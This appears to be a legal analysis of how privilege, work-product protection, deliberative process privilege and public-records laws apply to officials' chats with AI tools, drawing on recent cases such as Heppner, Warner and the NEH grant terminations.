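Lawyers' professional duty of confidentiality is wider than the privilege because it covers all information about a client's matter, whatever its source. ABA Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies that duty to generative AI. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting information about the matter into a self-learning tool, one that might reproduce it for other users. A standard clause in an engagement letter is not enough, and the lawyer should explain the risks and benefits for that matter. Lawyers should also read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has, and supervise how their staff use it.

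The ABA's opinions are advisory, but state rules are binding. A federal statute requires Justice Department lawyers to follow the ethics rules of the states where they work. For any government lawyer, the consent must come from an official authorized to give it for the agency, who may not be the colleague who asked the question. A lawyer who ignores these duties can be disciplined even if a court later finds the privilege intact, and complying with them does not guarantee that the privilege will survive.

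The ABA's opinions do not restrain clients, and in Heppner the client used Claude. Curl and Kshirsagar want bar associations to issue new guidance on when lawyers can direct clients to use AI without forfeiting privilege, and to require lawyers to advise clients about these tools. Without waiting for the bar, a government lawyer can add a line at the top of each memo telling recipients which AI tools the agency has approved for legal advice and not to put the memo into any other. That line would give the agency evidence that it had tried to keep the advice confidential and that an employee who pasted it elsewhere had no authority to do so.

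## Are prompts written to prepare for litigation protected?

Prompts written to prepare for litigation are often protected as work product, and this protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client, so sharing them with an outsider usually ends it. Work-product protection is meant to stop one side in a lawsuit from using the other side's preparation. The Supreme Court recognised it in Hickman v. Taylor (1947), where a lawyer suing over a sunken tugboat demanded the witness statements that the owners' lawyer had collected. Showing preparatory material to a consultant or a friend does not help the opponent, so it does not normally end the protection.

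Disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, ends work-product protection. In United States v. AT&T (1980), MCI had given the Justice Department papers from its own litigation against AT&T. The D.C. Circuit found no waiver, because MCI and the department were on the same side against the same company. The telephone company Qwest, by contrast, gave documents to federal agencies that were investigating it, and in 2006 the Tenth Circuit let investors suing Qwest have them too.

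A chatbot provider usually has no stake in the user's lawsuit, so it is an outsider but not an adversary. The opposing party could subpoena the provider, but that possibility alone should not waive work-product protection, since papers can still be work product when somebody else holds them.

### Users without a lawyer

Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, applied this rule to ChatGPT on February 10, 2026, the same day Rakoff ruled from the bench in Heppner. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing Gilbarco for employment discrimination. After the exchange of factual evidence closed, the defendants demanded everything concerning her use of AI tools in the case. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the only support they offered for their argument that she had waived protection was a Law360 article "posing rhetorical questions". Patti called the request a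 fishing expedition and refused it. He held that the defendants wanted Warner's thought process rather than any existing evidence, and that ordering her to produce it "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

On waiver, Patti wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", while accepting that they might have administrators behind the scenes. Lawyers often quote the phrase, but Warner would have kept her protection even if ChatGPT were a person, because it was not Gilbarco's ally. The phrase would matter more for attorney-client privilege, which telling any outsider can waive. The administrators are a problem there because they are people, and some of them may read chats. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege. The decision therefore gives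 little support to an official who has pasted a lawyer's memo into ChatGPT.

Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave a fuller explanation in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, a Colorado employment case in which the plaintiff also represented himself. She began with Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3), which covers material prepared for litigation "by or for another party or its representative". Before 1970 some courts protected only what lawyers had written, and the drafters added these words to end that practice. She also thought it unfair to hold people without lawyers to the same standards as everyone else while denying them the same protection. On waiver, she reasoned that an adversary was very unlikely to see a user's chats without a court order or other legal process.

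The plaintiffs in a New York business dispute subpoenaed OpenAI directly for the prompts, uploads and outputs that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to prepare court papers, and for any chats mentioning them or their company. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, quashed the subpoenas on June 4, taking her reasoning from Morgan, including the "entirely reasonable" remark about privacy. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and could lead to sanctions.

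Assini is weaker authority than its result suggests. New York's rule gives this kind of protection only to material prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation", and the person claiming it must prove each element. Fischer stated that test but did not explain how Recchio met it, and she did not review the chats. Another New York judge could agree with her about waiver and still order production of a chat that also served a purpose other than litigation.

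### Users with a lawyer

Heppner had lawyers when he used Claude to write his reports, but they had not asked him to. Rakoff assumed for argument's sake that Heppner was preparing for litigation and held that the reports were still not work product. He read Second Circuit precedent as protecting a lawyer's thinking, so the doctrine covers documents that a lawyer or a lawyer's agent prepared, or that reveal the lawyer's strategy. Heppner's counsel conceded that the reports did "affect" the defence's strategy later but did not "reflect" it when Heppner wrote them.

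One of the two authorities Heppner relied on was a rule of criminal procedure that protects documents "made by the defendant" during the defence of a case, even if no lawyer was involved. Rakoff held that the rule limits only what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, and agents had seized these documents under a search warrant. If prosecutors had requested them in discovery instead, Heppner would have had a good argument for withholding them.

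The other authority was Shih v. Petal Card, a 2021 civil case from the same court. A magistrate judge there let a plaintiff withhold messages she had exchanged in preparation for the suit with the man who was then her lawyer and later her husband. The judge held that it did not matter whether he was acting as her counsel at the time or whether any lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff disagreed because he thought that approach undermined the doctrine's purpose of giving lawyers a private space to prepare.

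Four months later a Texas judge reached the opposite result on similar facts. Kris Tate, the non-lawyer principal of Tate Group Automotive, had used ChatGPT to work through a commercial dispute that went to court. In *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect*, Schwegmann and Barnes (2026) say he "did much the same thing" as Heppner. When the defendants demanded the chats, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read them privately and ruled on June 3 that most of them were work product. The company had lawyers, but Tate did not need to show that one had asked for the chats, because Texas Rule 192.5 covers material that a party prepares for litigation as well as material that others prepare for the party. Dorfman also found no waiver, following Warner and Morgan.

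| Case | Who wrote the prompts | Lawyer's part | Rule applied | Did using the tool waive protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner (federal, Michigan) | Plaintiff | She had none | Federal Civil Rule 26(b)(3) | No |
| Heppner (federal, New York) | Criminal defendant | Had not asked for the work | Judge-made doctrine, as the Second Circuit reads it | Not decided for work product |
| Morgan (federal, Colorado) | Plaintiff | He had none | Federal Civil Rule 26(b)(3) | No |
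| Tate Group (Texas) | Company's principal | Company had lawyers | Texas Rule 192.5 | No |
| Assini (New York State) | Defendant | He had none | New York CPLR 3101(d) | No |

### How far the courts disagree

The courts in these cases do not conflict on waiver. In Heppner, Rakoff did not find that sharing work product with an AI tool waives the protection, although Foley & Lardner say he did. In his view, Heppner's reports had never been work product, so there was no protection to waive. His remark about waiver is in a footnote to his discussion of attorney-client privilege.

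A future judge could still rely on Rakoff's reading of Anthropic's privacy policy to find waiver, because the policy allowed disclosure to government authorities and the government is the adversary in a criminal case. This argument is stronger for prosecutors than for a private company suing an agency, although the policy also let Anthropic disclose data in connection with disputes and litigation.

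Courts disagree about whether a party with a lawyer can create work product alone. Perkins Coie argues that Heppner and Warner are consistent, and Lee and colleagues say the civil decisions distinguish Heppner because he acted apart from his lawyers. That distinction explains Warner, Morgan and Assini, where the litigants represented themselves, but not Tate Group, where the company had lawyers and its principal was not one of them. The wording of the Texas rule better explains that decision.

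The federal civil rule has nearly the same wording, and this is where Rakoff's position is hardest to defend. He could have limited his ruling to criminal cases, but he also rejected Shih, a civil decision, without discussing the text of Rule 26(b)(3), which covers a party as well as its representative. McGuireWoods found his rejection of the work-product claim surprising. He had some support, including a brief 2013 Second Circuit order that refused protection to papers by someone who was not acting as the plaintiffs' attorney. I expect most judges in civil cases to follow the text of the rule, but a litigant in Manhattan cannot count on it.

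Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions on AI chats in about four months, none of them from an appeals court. The judge in Tym v. Cerno was among those who followed Morgan, but did so "at this time and for this case only".

### What an opponent can still get

Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation, but not the underlying evidence. If an agency's lawyer asks a model to find the weak points in 4,000 emails, a vendor suing the agency can still demand the emails. The vendor can also try to overcome the protection for the model's output by showing substantial need. According to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), opponents are likely to argue that AI outputs are only compilations of fact, which get less protection than a lawyer's opinions. A plain timeline may well be such a compilation,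 but an opponent who already has the emails will struggle to show a substantial need for it.

The level of protection also depends on whose opinions a prompt records. Dominguez Braswell read the federal rule as giving its strongest protection to the mental impressions of lawyers and other representatives, and only ordinary protection to a party's own. A prompt in which an agency lawyer ranks the arguments likely to lose should therefore be about as well protected as any document in the case.

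Judges have been less protective of what users upload. Dominguez Braswell ordered the plaintiff in Morgan to name any AI tool into which he had put the defendant's confidential information. She also barred both sides from using such information in any AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on it, restricts disclosure and allows deletion on request. Dorfman ordered Tate Group to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT, by the page numbers that lawyers stamp on evidence. Such a list can reveal strategy, and a federal appeals court held in 1985 that a lawyer's selection of documents can itself be work product. The list reveals much more when a lawyer has uploaded 12 documents out of 9,000 than when the lawyer has uploaded the opponent's entire production.

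In Warner, the court had already barred uploads of confidential documents to AI platforms, and Patti noted that there was no evidence Warner had broken that order. In the Airbnb case, according to Robinson, Tillman conceded that Codex had reviewed a confidential expert report, and he had not first given the written certification of safeguards that the court's order required. Agencies often receive trade secrets and personnel records from opposing parties, so their lawyers can violate a protective order with a prompt even if it qualifies as work product.

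Testifying experts get the least protection. In Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon, a suit over pollution from a Connecticut fuel terminal, the historian Naomi Oreskes was an expert witness for the environmental group. Her research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select which of the defendants' documents she would read. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that in November Judge Vernon Oliver upheld an order to disclose her team's prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions. He gave the group until December 18 to comply, though it had told Shell more than a year earlier that nobody had saved the experimental prompts. An agency that calls an outside expert should expect the same demand and keep the prompts.

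### Agency litigators and policy staff

According to the National Law Review, the case that matters most and remains unresolved is a represented party using enterprise AI at a lawyer's direction. An agency in court is ordinarily in this position, and this should be the easiest case to decide. The prompts meet Rakoff's test because a lawyer wrote or requested them, and they also meet the broader tests in Texas and Rule 26(b)(3). If a programme manager is gathering facts for a lawsuit, the agency's lawyer can request the work in a one-line email, which removes the point on which Heppner lost.

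State attorneys general benefit from this protection more than most officials because much of their work is litigation or leads to it. The protection can begin before anyone files a complaint. In SafeCard Services v. SEC (1991), the D.C. Circuit held that a lawyer sufficiently anticipates litigation when investigating a specific possible violation by a specific party. A prompt analysing one lender's treatment of borrowers would meet that test, while a prompt asking which industries deserve attention next year probably would not.

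An attorney general should be wary of the usual waiver rule in one situation, when the office is preparing a case against its own AI provider. If it uses Microsoft's model to prepare a suit against Microsoft, or OpenAI's to investigate OpenAI, it is putting its preparation on an adversary's servers. A contract that bars the company from reading the chats would help, and the office could argue that it had disclosed nothing, but using another provider would be simpler.

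Policy staff get much less protection. Federal courts ask whether the author prepared a document because of expected litigation, and most government writing would exist whether or not anybody sued. The general possibility that someone may challenge a rule is not enough. If it were, nearly everything an agency writes would qualify. In Coastal States Gas v. Department of Energy (1980), the D.C. Circuit refused work-product protection to memos in which regional lawyers told auditors how to apply the regulations, partly because the lawyers had no particular claim in mind.

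The same court has been more generous to lawyers anticipating a lawsuit. In 1987 it protected Internal Revenue Service memos that predicted the legal challenges to a proposed programme, the available defences and the likely outcome. Assessing how the agency would fare in court is closer to trial preparation than explaining what a regulation means.

### One lawyer's notes, written twice

Suppose a vendor sues an agency for cancelling its contract. The agency's deputy general counsel types into its hosted model that the termination letter went out two days late, that the programme manager will make a poor witness, and that the agency should settle for anything under $400,000. The deputy then asks for the best reply to each of the vendor's likely arguments. All of this is opinion work product, whether the case is in Michigan, Texas or Rakoff's courtroom. The vendor can get the letter and question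 the manager under oath, but it should not be able to get the chat.

If the deputy had typed the same notes into a personal ChatGPT account, the work-product claim would probably survive, because OpenAI is unlikely to volunteer the chat to the vendor. The deputy might still have breached the professional duty of confidentiality and the agency's own rules. If the notes also summarised advice to the agency's head, the vendor could argue that the agency had waived attorney-client privilege in that advice, but would still have to defeat the work-product claim to read the chat.

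A few months later the same deputy is drafting a rule on when the agency may cancel contracts, and nobody has threatened to sue. The deputy types that the statute's phrase "material breach" is ambiguous and that the narrower of its two readings will be easier for contracting officers to apply. These notes are not work product, even though they record a lawyer's candid thinking, because the deputy would have written them without any lawsuit in prospect. To protect them, the agency would have to rely on attorney-client privilege, if the notes were part of advising the agency, or on the deliberative process privilege. If the deputy used the personal account, the lenient waiver rule for work product would not apply to the notes.

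Suppose the deputy adds a paragraph to the second chat predicting that a contractors' association will challenge the narrower reading and explaining how the agency would defend it. In Washington, that paragraph has a fair claim to protection under the 1987 decision, and a judge could order the agency to black it out and release the rest of the chat. In a New York state court, the agency would have to show that it prepared the paragraph solely for litigation, although New York has a separate and stronger rule for lawyers' own work product. The deputy can avoid most of that argument by opening a new chat for the lawsuit.

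## Can an agency still claim deliberative process privilege over its chats?

An agency can probably still claim this privilege over prompts that its officials write before a decision, if they use a tool the agency has under contract. Its claim over the model's answers is weaker. The privilege may not help when somebody sues over officials' motives, as the government found after staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used ChatGPT to help pick humanities grants to cancel.

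### What an agency has to show

The privilege covers a document only if it is predecisional, meaning it was written before the agency settled the matter, and deliberative, meaning it was part of working out what to do. In NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck (1975), the Supreme Court considered memos in which lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board decided whether to bring cases. A memo declining to bring a case ended the matter, so the public could read it, but a memo sending a case forward was not final because the Board still had to rule.

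Five years later, in Coastal States, the D.C. Circuit said the privilege covers drafts, recommendations and other papers that reflect "the personal opinions of the writer" rather than agency policy. The regional lawyers' memos in that case, which did not qualify as work product, also fell outside this privilege because the agency's auditors treated them as working law.

Many chats never lead to a decision, but the Supreme Court has held that unused drafts can still be privileged. In Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club (2021), two wildlife agencies had drafted opinions that a proposed rule on power plants' cooling water would endanger protected species. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed the rule before they finished. The drafts contained the agencies' last views on the abandoned version, but the Court held that they were still drafts because the agencies had never treated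 them as final. An official who asks a model for three versions of a rule and uses none of them should be able to rely on the same reasoning.

Prompts written after a decision are harder to protect. An official who has already decided to cancel a contract, for example, might ask a model to help write the justification. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit considered drafts of a Justice Department letter requesting a citizenship question on the census. Officials had already decided to make the request, but the court held that drafts could still be predecisional while officials were working out what reasons to give. The contract official might therefore be able to withhold a prompt that tests one justification against another, but not one that asks the model to fix the grammar of the finished letter.

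The privilege does not generally cover facts, unless the choice of facts reveals somebody's judgment. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit let the EPA withhold staff summaries of more than 9,000 pages of evidence about the pesticide DDT, because deciding what the agency's head needed to read was part of the deliberation. An audit log that records only when an official used Copilot contains no judgment, so the privilege does not cover it.

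In a lawsuit, a senior official normally has to consider the material personally and claim the privilege formally, explaining what each item is. This is manageable for a dozen memos but much more work for a year of one office's chats, most of which have no title. An agency that makes a blanket claim over all the chats risks losing the privilege for all of them.

Under FOIA, the agency relies on Exemption 5, which covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters" that an opponent could not get in litigation. The agency must therefore show both that the record stayed inside government and that a privilege covers it. The deliberative process privilege lapses under the exemption once a record is 25 years old. Since 2016, an agency must also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, and in 2021 the D.C. Circuit rejected boilerplate predictions that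 officials would become less candid.

### Does a chat leave the agency?

An official's prompt leaves the agency for a company's server, and the answer comes back from there. Courts have faced a similar problem with human advisers. Under the consultant corollary, they treat some outsiders as part of the agency when it asks for their advice. The D.C. Circuit applied the corollary in 1989 to a journal reviewer's comments on a paper by government scientists, and in 2008 to lawyers who had advised the Defense Department without pay on rules for military commissions. The Ninth Circuit adopted it in 2021, in a case about a consulting firm that had worked on a hiring test for air traffic controllers.

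The Supreme Court set a limit in Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users (2001). While deciding how to divide scarce water in the Klamath River basin, the department had exchanged documents with Indian tribes that claimed some of it, and an association of irrigators requested those documents under FOIA. The Court did not decide whether the corollary was good law, but held that even if it was, the tribes were not like consultants. A consultant, Justice David Souter wrote, "does not represent an interest of its own" or of another client when advising the agency. The tribes wanted water that the irrigators also wanted. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit relied on the same distinction when it refused to treat congressional staff as consultants to the health department on replacing the Affordable Care Act.

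An agency's simplest argument is that it has consulted nobody. Officials have kept drafts on Microsoft's servers for years, and storing a draft there does not stop it from being internal. A judge who regards chatbots as "tools, not persons", as Patti did in Warner, would probably accept this. A judge who follows Rakoff in treating Claude and its provider as outsiders might not, but the agency could then rely on the consultant corollary. OpenAI has no stake in whether a county gets a bridge grant, and it earns the same fee whatever the model recommends. If unpaid lawyers with no contract can count as insiders, there is a good case that a contractor with confidentiality duties can too.

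The opposing argument is strongest for consumer accounts, where the provider may keep the text and train its own models on it. That gives the provider an interest of its own, though probably not the kind Souter meant. Every paid consultant has a commercial interest, and many use what they learn on the next job. The tribes ran into difficulty because they wanted a particular decision that would leave others worse off. Training rights seem more relevant to whether the agency kept the prompt confidential than to whether the provider was an interested party.

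Sometimes the provider does want a particular decision. Suppose a procurement officer asks ChatGPT to compare bids from OpenAI and Google, or an official uses Claude to draft rules for AI companies. A requester could argue that the company's interest is as direct as the tribes' was. The agency would reply that nobody at the company lobbied anyone or even knew about the question. That reply is strong for the prompt, which contains only the official's words, but weaker for the answer, because the company trained the model that produced it and the agency can't easily prove that the training didn't bias the answer.

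If a chat does count as a disclosure to an outsider, the agency should lose less protection than it would for legal advice. In In re Sealed Case (1997), the D.C. Circuit held that releasing a deliberative document waives the privilege for that document but not for related ones. The same court applies a much harsher rule to attorney-client privilege, under which even an accidental disclosure can expose other advice on the subject. If an official pastes half a draft policy into a personal ChatGPT account, the agency might lose the privilege for that half but keep it for the rest. The agency could also argue, as it could with legal advice, that the official had no authority to waive the privilege.

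Federal courts may not yet have decided whether a prompt to a private company's model is an intra-agency record, and the Justice Department, which advises other agencies on FOIA, may not have issued guidance on the question. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024) quotes Enid Zhou, a lawyer there, predicting that agencies would use the privilege, which she thought they already abused, to withhold some AI output.

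### Is the model's answer anybody's deliberation?

A prompt shows what an official was thinking, but the model's answer is text that no official wrote and perhaps nobody read in full. On a strict reading of Coastal States, the answer does not reflect the personal opinions of any writer whose candour the privilege is meant to encourage. Officials may hold back if they expect their doubts to be published, but the prospect of publication does not change what a model produces. A requester could fairly compare a general answer about contract law to a market report bought off the shelf, which an agency could not withhold as deliberation.

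The agency's best reply is that a model's answer often reveals what the official asked. If a model responds with four ways to cancel a contract before an audit comes out, readers can tell what the official had in mind without seeing the prompt. Courts have also protected drafts because readers could compare them with the final version and see what the agency changed. The D.C. Circuit let the Air Force withhold drafts of its official histories for this reason in 1982 and 1987. Anyone with a model's draft and the final rule could make the same comparison.

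The DDT case gives an agency weaker support when a model wrote the summaries. The court protected the summaries in that case because staff had exercised judgment about the evidence, whereas software makes most of the selection when a model summarises 4,000 emails. An official who tells the model to look for late deliveries that the vendor blamed on the agency has still chosen a theory of the case, which shapes the resulting list, but one who types "summarise these" has chosen very little.

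These differences make an all-or-nothing rule for output unattractive. FOIA already requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material, so a court could order an agency to release a model's general explanation of the law but let it redact passages that reflect the options the official was considering. FOIA's foreseeable-harm requirement also supports this approach, because an agency can plausibly describe the harm in publishing an official's tentative question but will struggle to describe any in publishing a generic answer.

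Under Sears, an agency loses the privilege for a recommendation it expressly adopts as its reasoning, and the same rule should apply to a model's output. If an official pastes a model's paragraph into a decision letter as the explanation, that paragraph is public anyway. If the agency writes only that it adopts "the attached analysis", it has to disclose that analysis too, whether a person or a model wrote it.

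### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, funds research, archives and public history. In early 2025 its staff rated grants awarded since January 2021 for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. On March 12 two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders and took over the review. Neither had worked in government or grant-making before joining the administration.

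Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". According to the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he put 1,162 short grant descriptions into ChatGPT, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to answer yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

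Colleen McMahon, the federal district judge in Manhattan who heard the case, reviewed some of the answers in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). ChatGPT had classed as DEI a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, and a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. Its reason for the last ended with "#DEI". McMahon suggested that the model might have supplied reasons simply because the repeated requests implied that the user wanted them.

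Fox combined ChatGPT's results and the grants that NEH staff had flagged without it into a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. DOGE then reviewed about 400 other grants from the Biden years. By the association's count, it terminated 1,477 grants in all and spared about 40. The cancelled grants were worth more than $100 million.

A column headed "DEI Rationale" gave ChatGPT's reason for each grant it flagged. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, saw the column but did not know where the reasons came from. On April 1 he urged Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but conceded "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the advice and sent the termination notices under McDonald's name.

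### How the prompts came out

Three scholarly associations and, separately, the Authors Guild sued in May 2025. The government argued that McMahon should decide the case on the administrative record, meaning the papers the agency considered, and produced 27 documents. They included McDonald's email about the "DEI Rationale" column, but nothing that showed anyone had used AI. McMahon thought the government was wrong to limit the case to that record, because the suit was mainly about the First Amendment and the plaintiffs were entitled to discovery.

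On December 18 McMahon held that even the administrative record had to include what DOGE and other agencies had contributed. Four days later, in *Order* (McMahon, 2025), she found that the government had not reviewed the files of everyone involved in good faith, and she allowed the plaintiffs to question Fox, Cavanaugh and the NEH's leaders under oath. The government handed over about 3,700 documents on January 16, 2026, and these showed for the first time that DOGE had used ChatGPT.

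The most useful document was Fox's spreadsheet, which had a row for each grant with the prompt and ChatGPT's reply. He gave his deposition on January 28, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' index of the exhibits (ACLS, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers took him through the prompt and asked whether he had done anything to stop the model from discriminating by race, which he had not.

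McMahon's account of the prompts relies on the spreadsheet and the testimony. It is unclear whether the chat history in Fox's ChatGPT account survived. The plaintiffs could manage without it because Fox had copied the exchanges out, but a spreadsheet may not show everything a log would, such as earlier wordings of a question or answers he regenerated. McMahon set a February 13 deadline for any motion to punish the destruction of evidence.

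The dispute over privilege was about other documents. The government had listed about 400 items as privileged, and negotiation cut these to 96, many of them duplicates. At a hearing on February 2, McMahon called the dispute "piddling", according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). Three days later, McMahon's *Opinion and Order* (2026) required the government to produce all 96.

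Most of the 96 concerned attorney-client privilege. Some were emails among officials with no lawyer on them, and McMahon held that a shared wish to act lawfully did not turn these into legal communications. Others involved DOGE's lawyers, but the government could not cite any law authorising them to act as counsel to the NEH. If an official pastes advice from another agency's lawyer into a chat, that advice may likewise never have been privileged.

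McMahon rejected the privilege claim over the 16 documents withheld as deliberative for two reasons. Some did not meet the ordinary test. In one email chain, written three weeks after the terminations, staff asked how to process two grants that DOGE had missed by accident, which was administration rather than deliberation. She also held that when a lawsuit is about why the government acted, the privilege does not cover documents that are relevant because they reveal its reasons. She took this rule from a 1998 D.C. Circuit decision in which the court wrote that in such a case the privilege "does not enter the picture at all". On February 27 she refused to reconsider.

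Her opinion, issued eight days after the plaintiffs questioned Fox about the prompt, never mentions ChatGPT, so it is not a ruling on prompts. But it is hard to see why the same reasoning would not have applied to them, because "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" was close to direct evidence of the motive the plaintiffs alleged.

The government would have had trouble even without the rule about intent. It argued that McDonald had made the final decision, which would make ChatGPT's rationales predecisional advice to him. But McMahon found that DOGE had made the decision, so the lists look more like a record of it than advice about it, and under Sears the privilege does not protect such records.

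### Whose classifications were they?

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this on May 7, 2026, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" in a passage that SDNY Blog quotes. DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and set the criterion. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to carry them out. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

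McMahon was deciding who was responsible for the classifications, not whether they were privileged, but other agencies could use her reasoning to claim privilege. If there is "no distinction to be drawn" between the government and ChatGPT, as she wrote, then ChatGPT's answers look like the government's own documents, and an agency could argue that it never disclosed them to an outsider. The government's failed argument would have weakened such a claim, because an agency that attributes the thinking to the model would struggle to argue that the output records its officials' deliberations.

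McMahon also found that nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. An agency that wants the privilege for a model's output will have a stronger claim if it can show that an official read the answer, questioned it and changed it. Where officials only copied answers into a list, the prompt may contain the only deliberation.

### When a court can override the privilege

Even a chat that meets every condition has only qualified protection. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in In re Sealed Case lists what a judge should weigh: how relevant the evidence is, whether the litigant can get it elsewhere, how serious the case is, what part the government plays in it, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid in future. The availability of other evidence may weigh against protecting chats. An official who would once have discussed an idea with colleagues, who could testify,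 may now have discussed it only with a model, leaving the log as the only evidence. The risk of making officials more timid is real if their prompts are disclosed, but slight if only the model's answers are.

Evidence of misconduct can defeat the privilege with little weighing of competing interests. The same decision notes that courts routinely deny the privilege when there is reason to believe the documents may shed light on government misconduct. Trial judges in Washington have tended to read this exception narrowly and ask for evidence of serious wrongdoing, because almost everyone who sues an agency accuses it of acting unlawfully. A prompt asking a model how to word a memo so that inspectors miss a safety problem would meet that standard, but one showing that an official had misread a statute would not.

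McMahon's rule about intent also has limits. It applies to suits in which motive is part of the legal claim, such as discrimination or retaliation for speech. When the D.C. Circuit reconsidered its 1998 decision later that year, it explained that an ordinary claim that an agency acted arbitrarily does not open officials' motives to inspection without a showing of bad faith. Not all courts apply the rule automatically. In 2019, in the litigation over transgender people serving in the military, the Ninth Circuit told a trial judge to reconsider a disclosure order by balancing each side's interests, even though the plaintiffs were alleging discrimination.

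In an ordinary challenge to a regulation, an agency may not have to disclose that the chats exist. The D.C. Circuit held in 2019 that deliberative documents are not part of the administrative record, so an agency need not list them as withheld. If the humanities plaintiffs had sued in Washington and argued only that the terminations were arbitrary, the government might have kept Fox's spreadsheet out of the case. But McMahon's finding of bad faith in the search suggests that a judge there could also have ordered discovery.

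Someone who requests the same chats under FOIA cannot overcome the privilege by showing a need for them. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Exemption 5 covers whatever a litigant could not routinely obtain, so a particular requester's reasons don't matter, however good they are. Trial judges have disagreed about whether misconduct defeats the exemption. A journalist who wants an agency's prompts will therefore usually have to show that they were never deliberative, that they were written after the agency made its decision, or that releasing them would do no harm.

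## Can the public obtain officials' chat logs through records requests?

The public can sometimes obtain officials' chat logs, depending mostly on how the local law treats drafts. Reporters have obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from cities in Washington State, while Kentucky's attorney general let Louisville withhold every log from its mayor's office. An agency can also deny a request without claiming an exemption. Public-records laws, unlike discovery in a lawsuit, cover only government records, so the agency can answer that a chat is not a record, or that it does not hold the chat because the text is on a provider's server or in an employee's personal account.

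### Is the log a record, and does the agency hold it?

US state and British authorities have mostly said that officials' work chats with AI are records. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) says that both inputs and outputs are public records if they relate to public business. In the UK, *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, says that the law covers staff's work prompts and whatever they generate with AI for work, if the authority holds this material in recorded form. Conversations saved by an AI tool are in recorded form.

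The US federal test is less clear. In Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts (1989), the Supreme Court held that FOIA covers a document if the agency created or obtained it and controlled it when the request arrived. Typing a prompt at work meets the first condition, so most disputes will be about control. The D.C. Circuit considers factors including whether the agency can use and dispose of the document as it likes, whether staff relied on it, and whether it became part of the agency's files. In 1984 the same court held that a senior Justice Department official's phone slips and appointment calendar, which he kept for his own convenience, were not agency records, but that the daily agendas he circulated to staff were. A Copilot chat saved in an agency mailbox should usually count as an agency record, but a chat that one official had on a free account and never used is a more doubtful case.

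Storage outside the agency is a weaker reason to refuse a request. The D.C. Circuit held in 2016 that the White House science office could not refuse to search for its director's work emails merely because he kept them in an account at a private research centre. The supreme courts of Washington (2015) and California (2017) reached similar results under state law for messages on officials' own phones and in their own accounts. None of these cases involved a chatbot, but an official can usually export a chat history as easily as an old email.

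Some city officials' ChatGPT logs in Washington State apparently became public through records requests. KNKX and Cascade PBS, two public broadcasters, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of logs. Sanford (2025) reported in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* that several of the logs end with the employee asking ChatGPT how to export its history. Many staff had been using free accounts. Bellingham and Everett replied fastest and most fully, and Seattle sent its logs in instalments.

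### Notes and drafts

In September 2025, Josh Wood asked Louisville for every ChatGPT history that staff in the mayor's office had created that year on city devices or for their jobs. The city did not dispute that the logs were records, but it refused the request. Wood appealed to the state attorney general, whose office rules on such disputes before they reach a court. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025), issued on November 19, upheld the refusal in full.

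Kentucky's Open Records Act exempts "preliminary drafts" and "notes". The office treated prompts as notes. It quoted its 1978 opinion about the yellow pads that officials fill with outlines and doodles, and called ChatGPT the newest tool of that kind. It treated outputs as drafts because Louisville said city policy requires a person to review everything AI generates, so an output can never be final. In Kentucky, a first draft stays exempt even after the agency publishes the finished document.

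Wood had argued that typing into ChatGPT is a conversation with an outside entity, unlike the frank discussion among public employees that the exemption exists to protect. He cited a 2018 decision by the same office. The office replied that the earlier decision concerned messages to people outside an agency, under a different exemption, whereas these logs recorded the city's "use of a software tool". Patti took a similar view of chatbots in Warner. Whether ChatGPT counts as an outside entity may not have mattered much, because the exemption for drafts and notes also covers correspondence with private individuals, unless it gives notice of a final action. But a company is not obviously a private individual, so winning the point could still have helped Wood.

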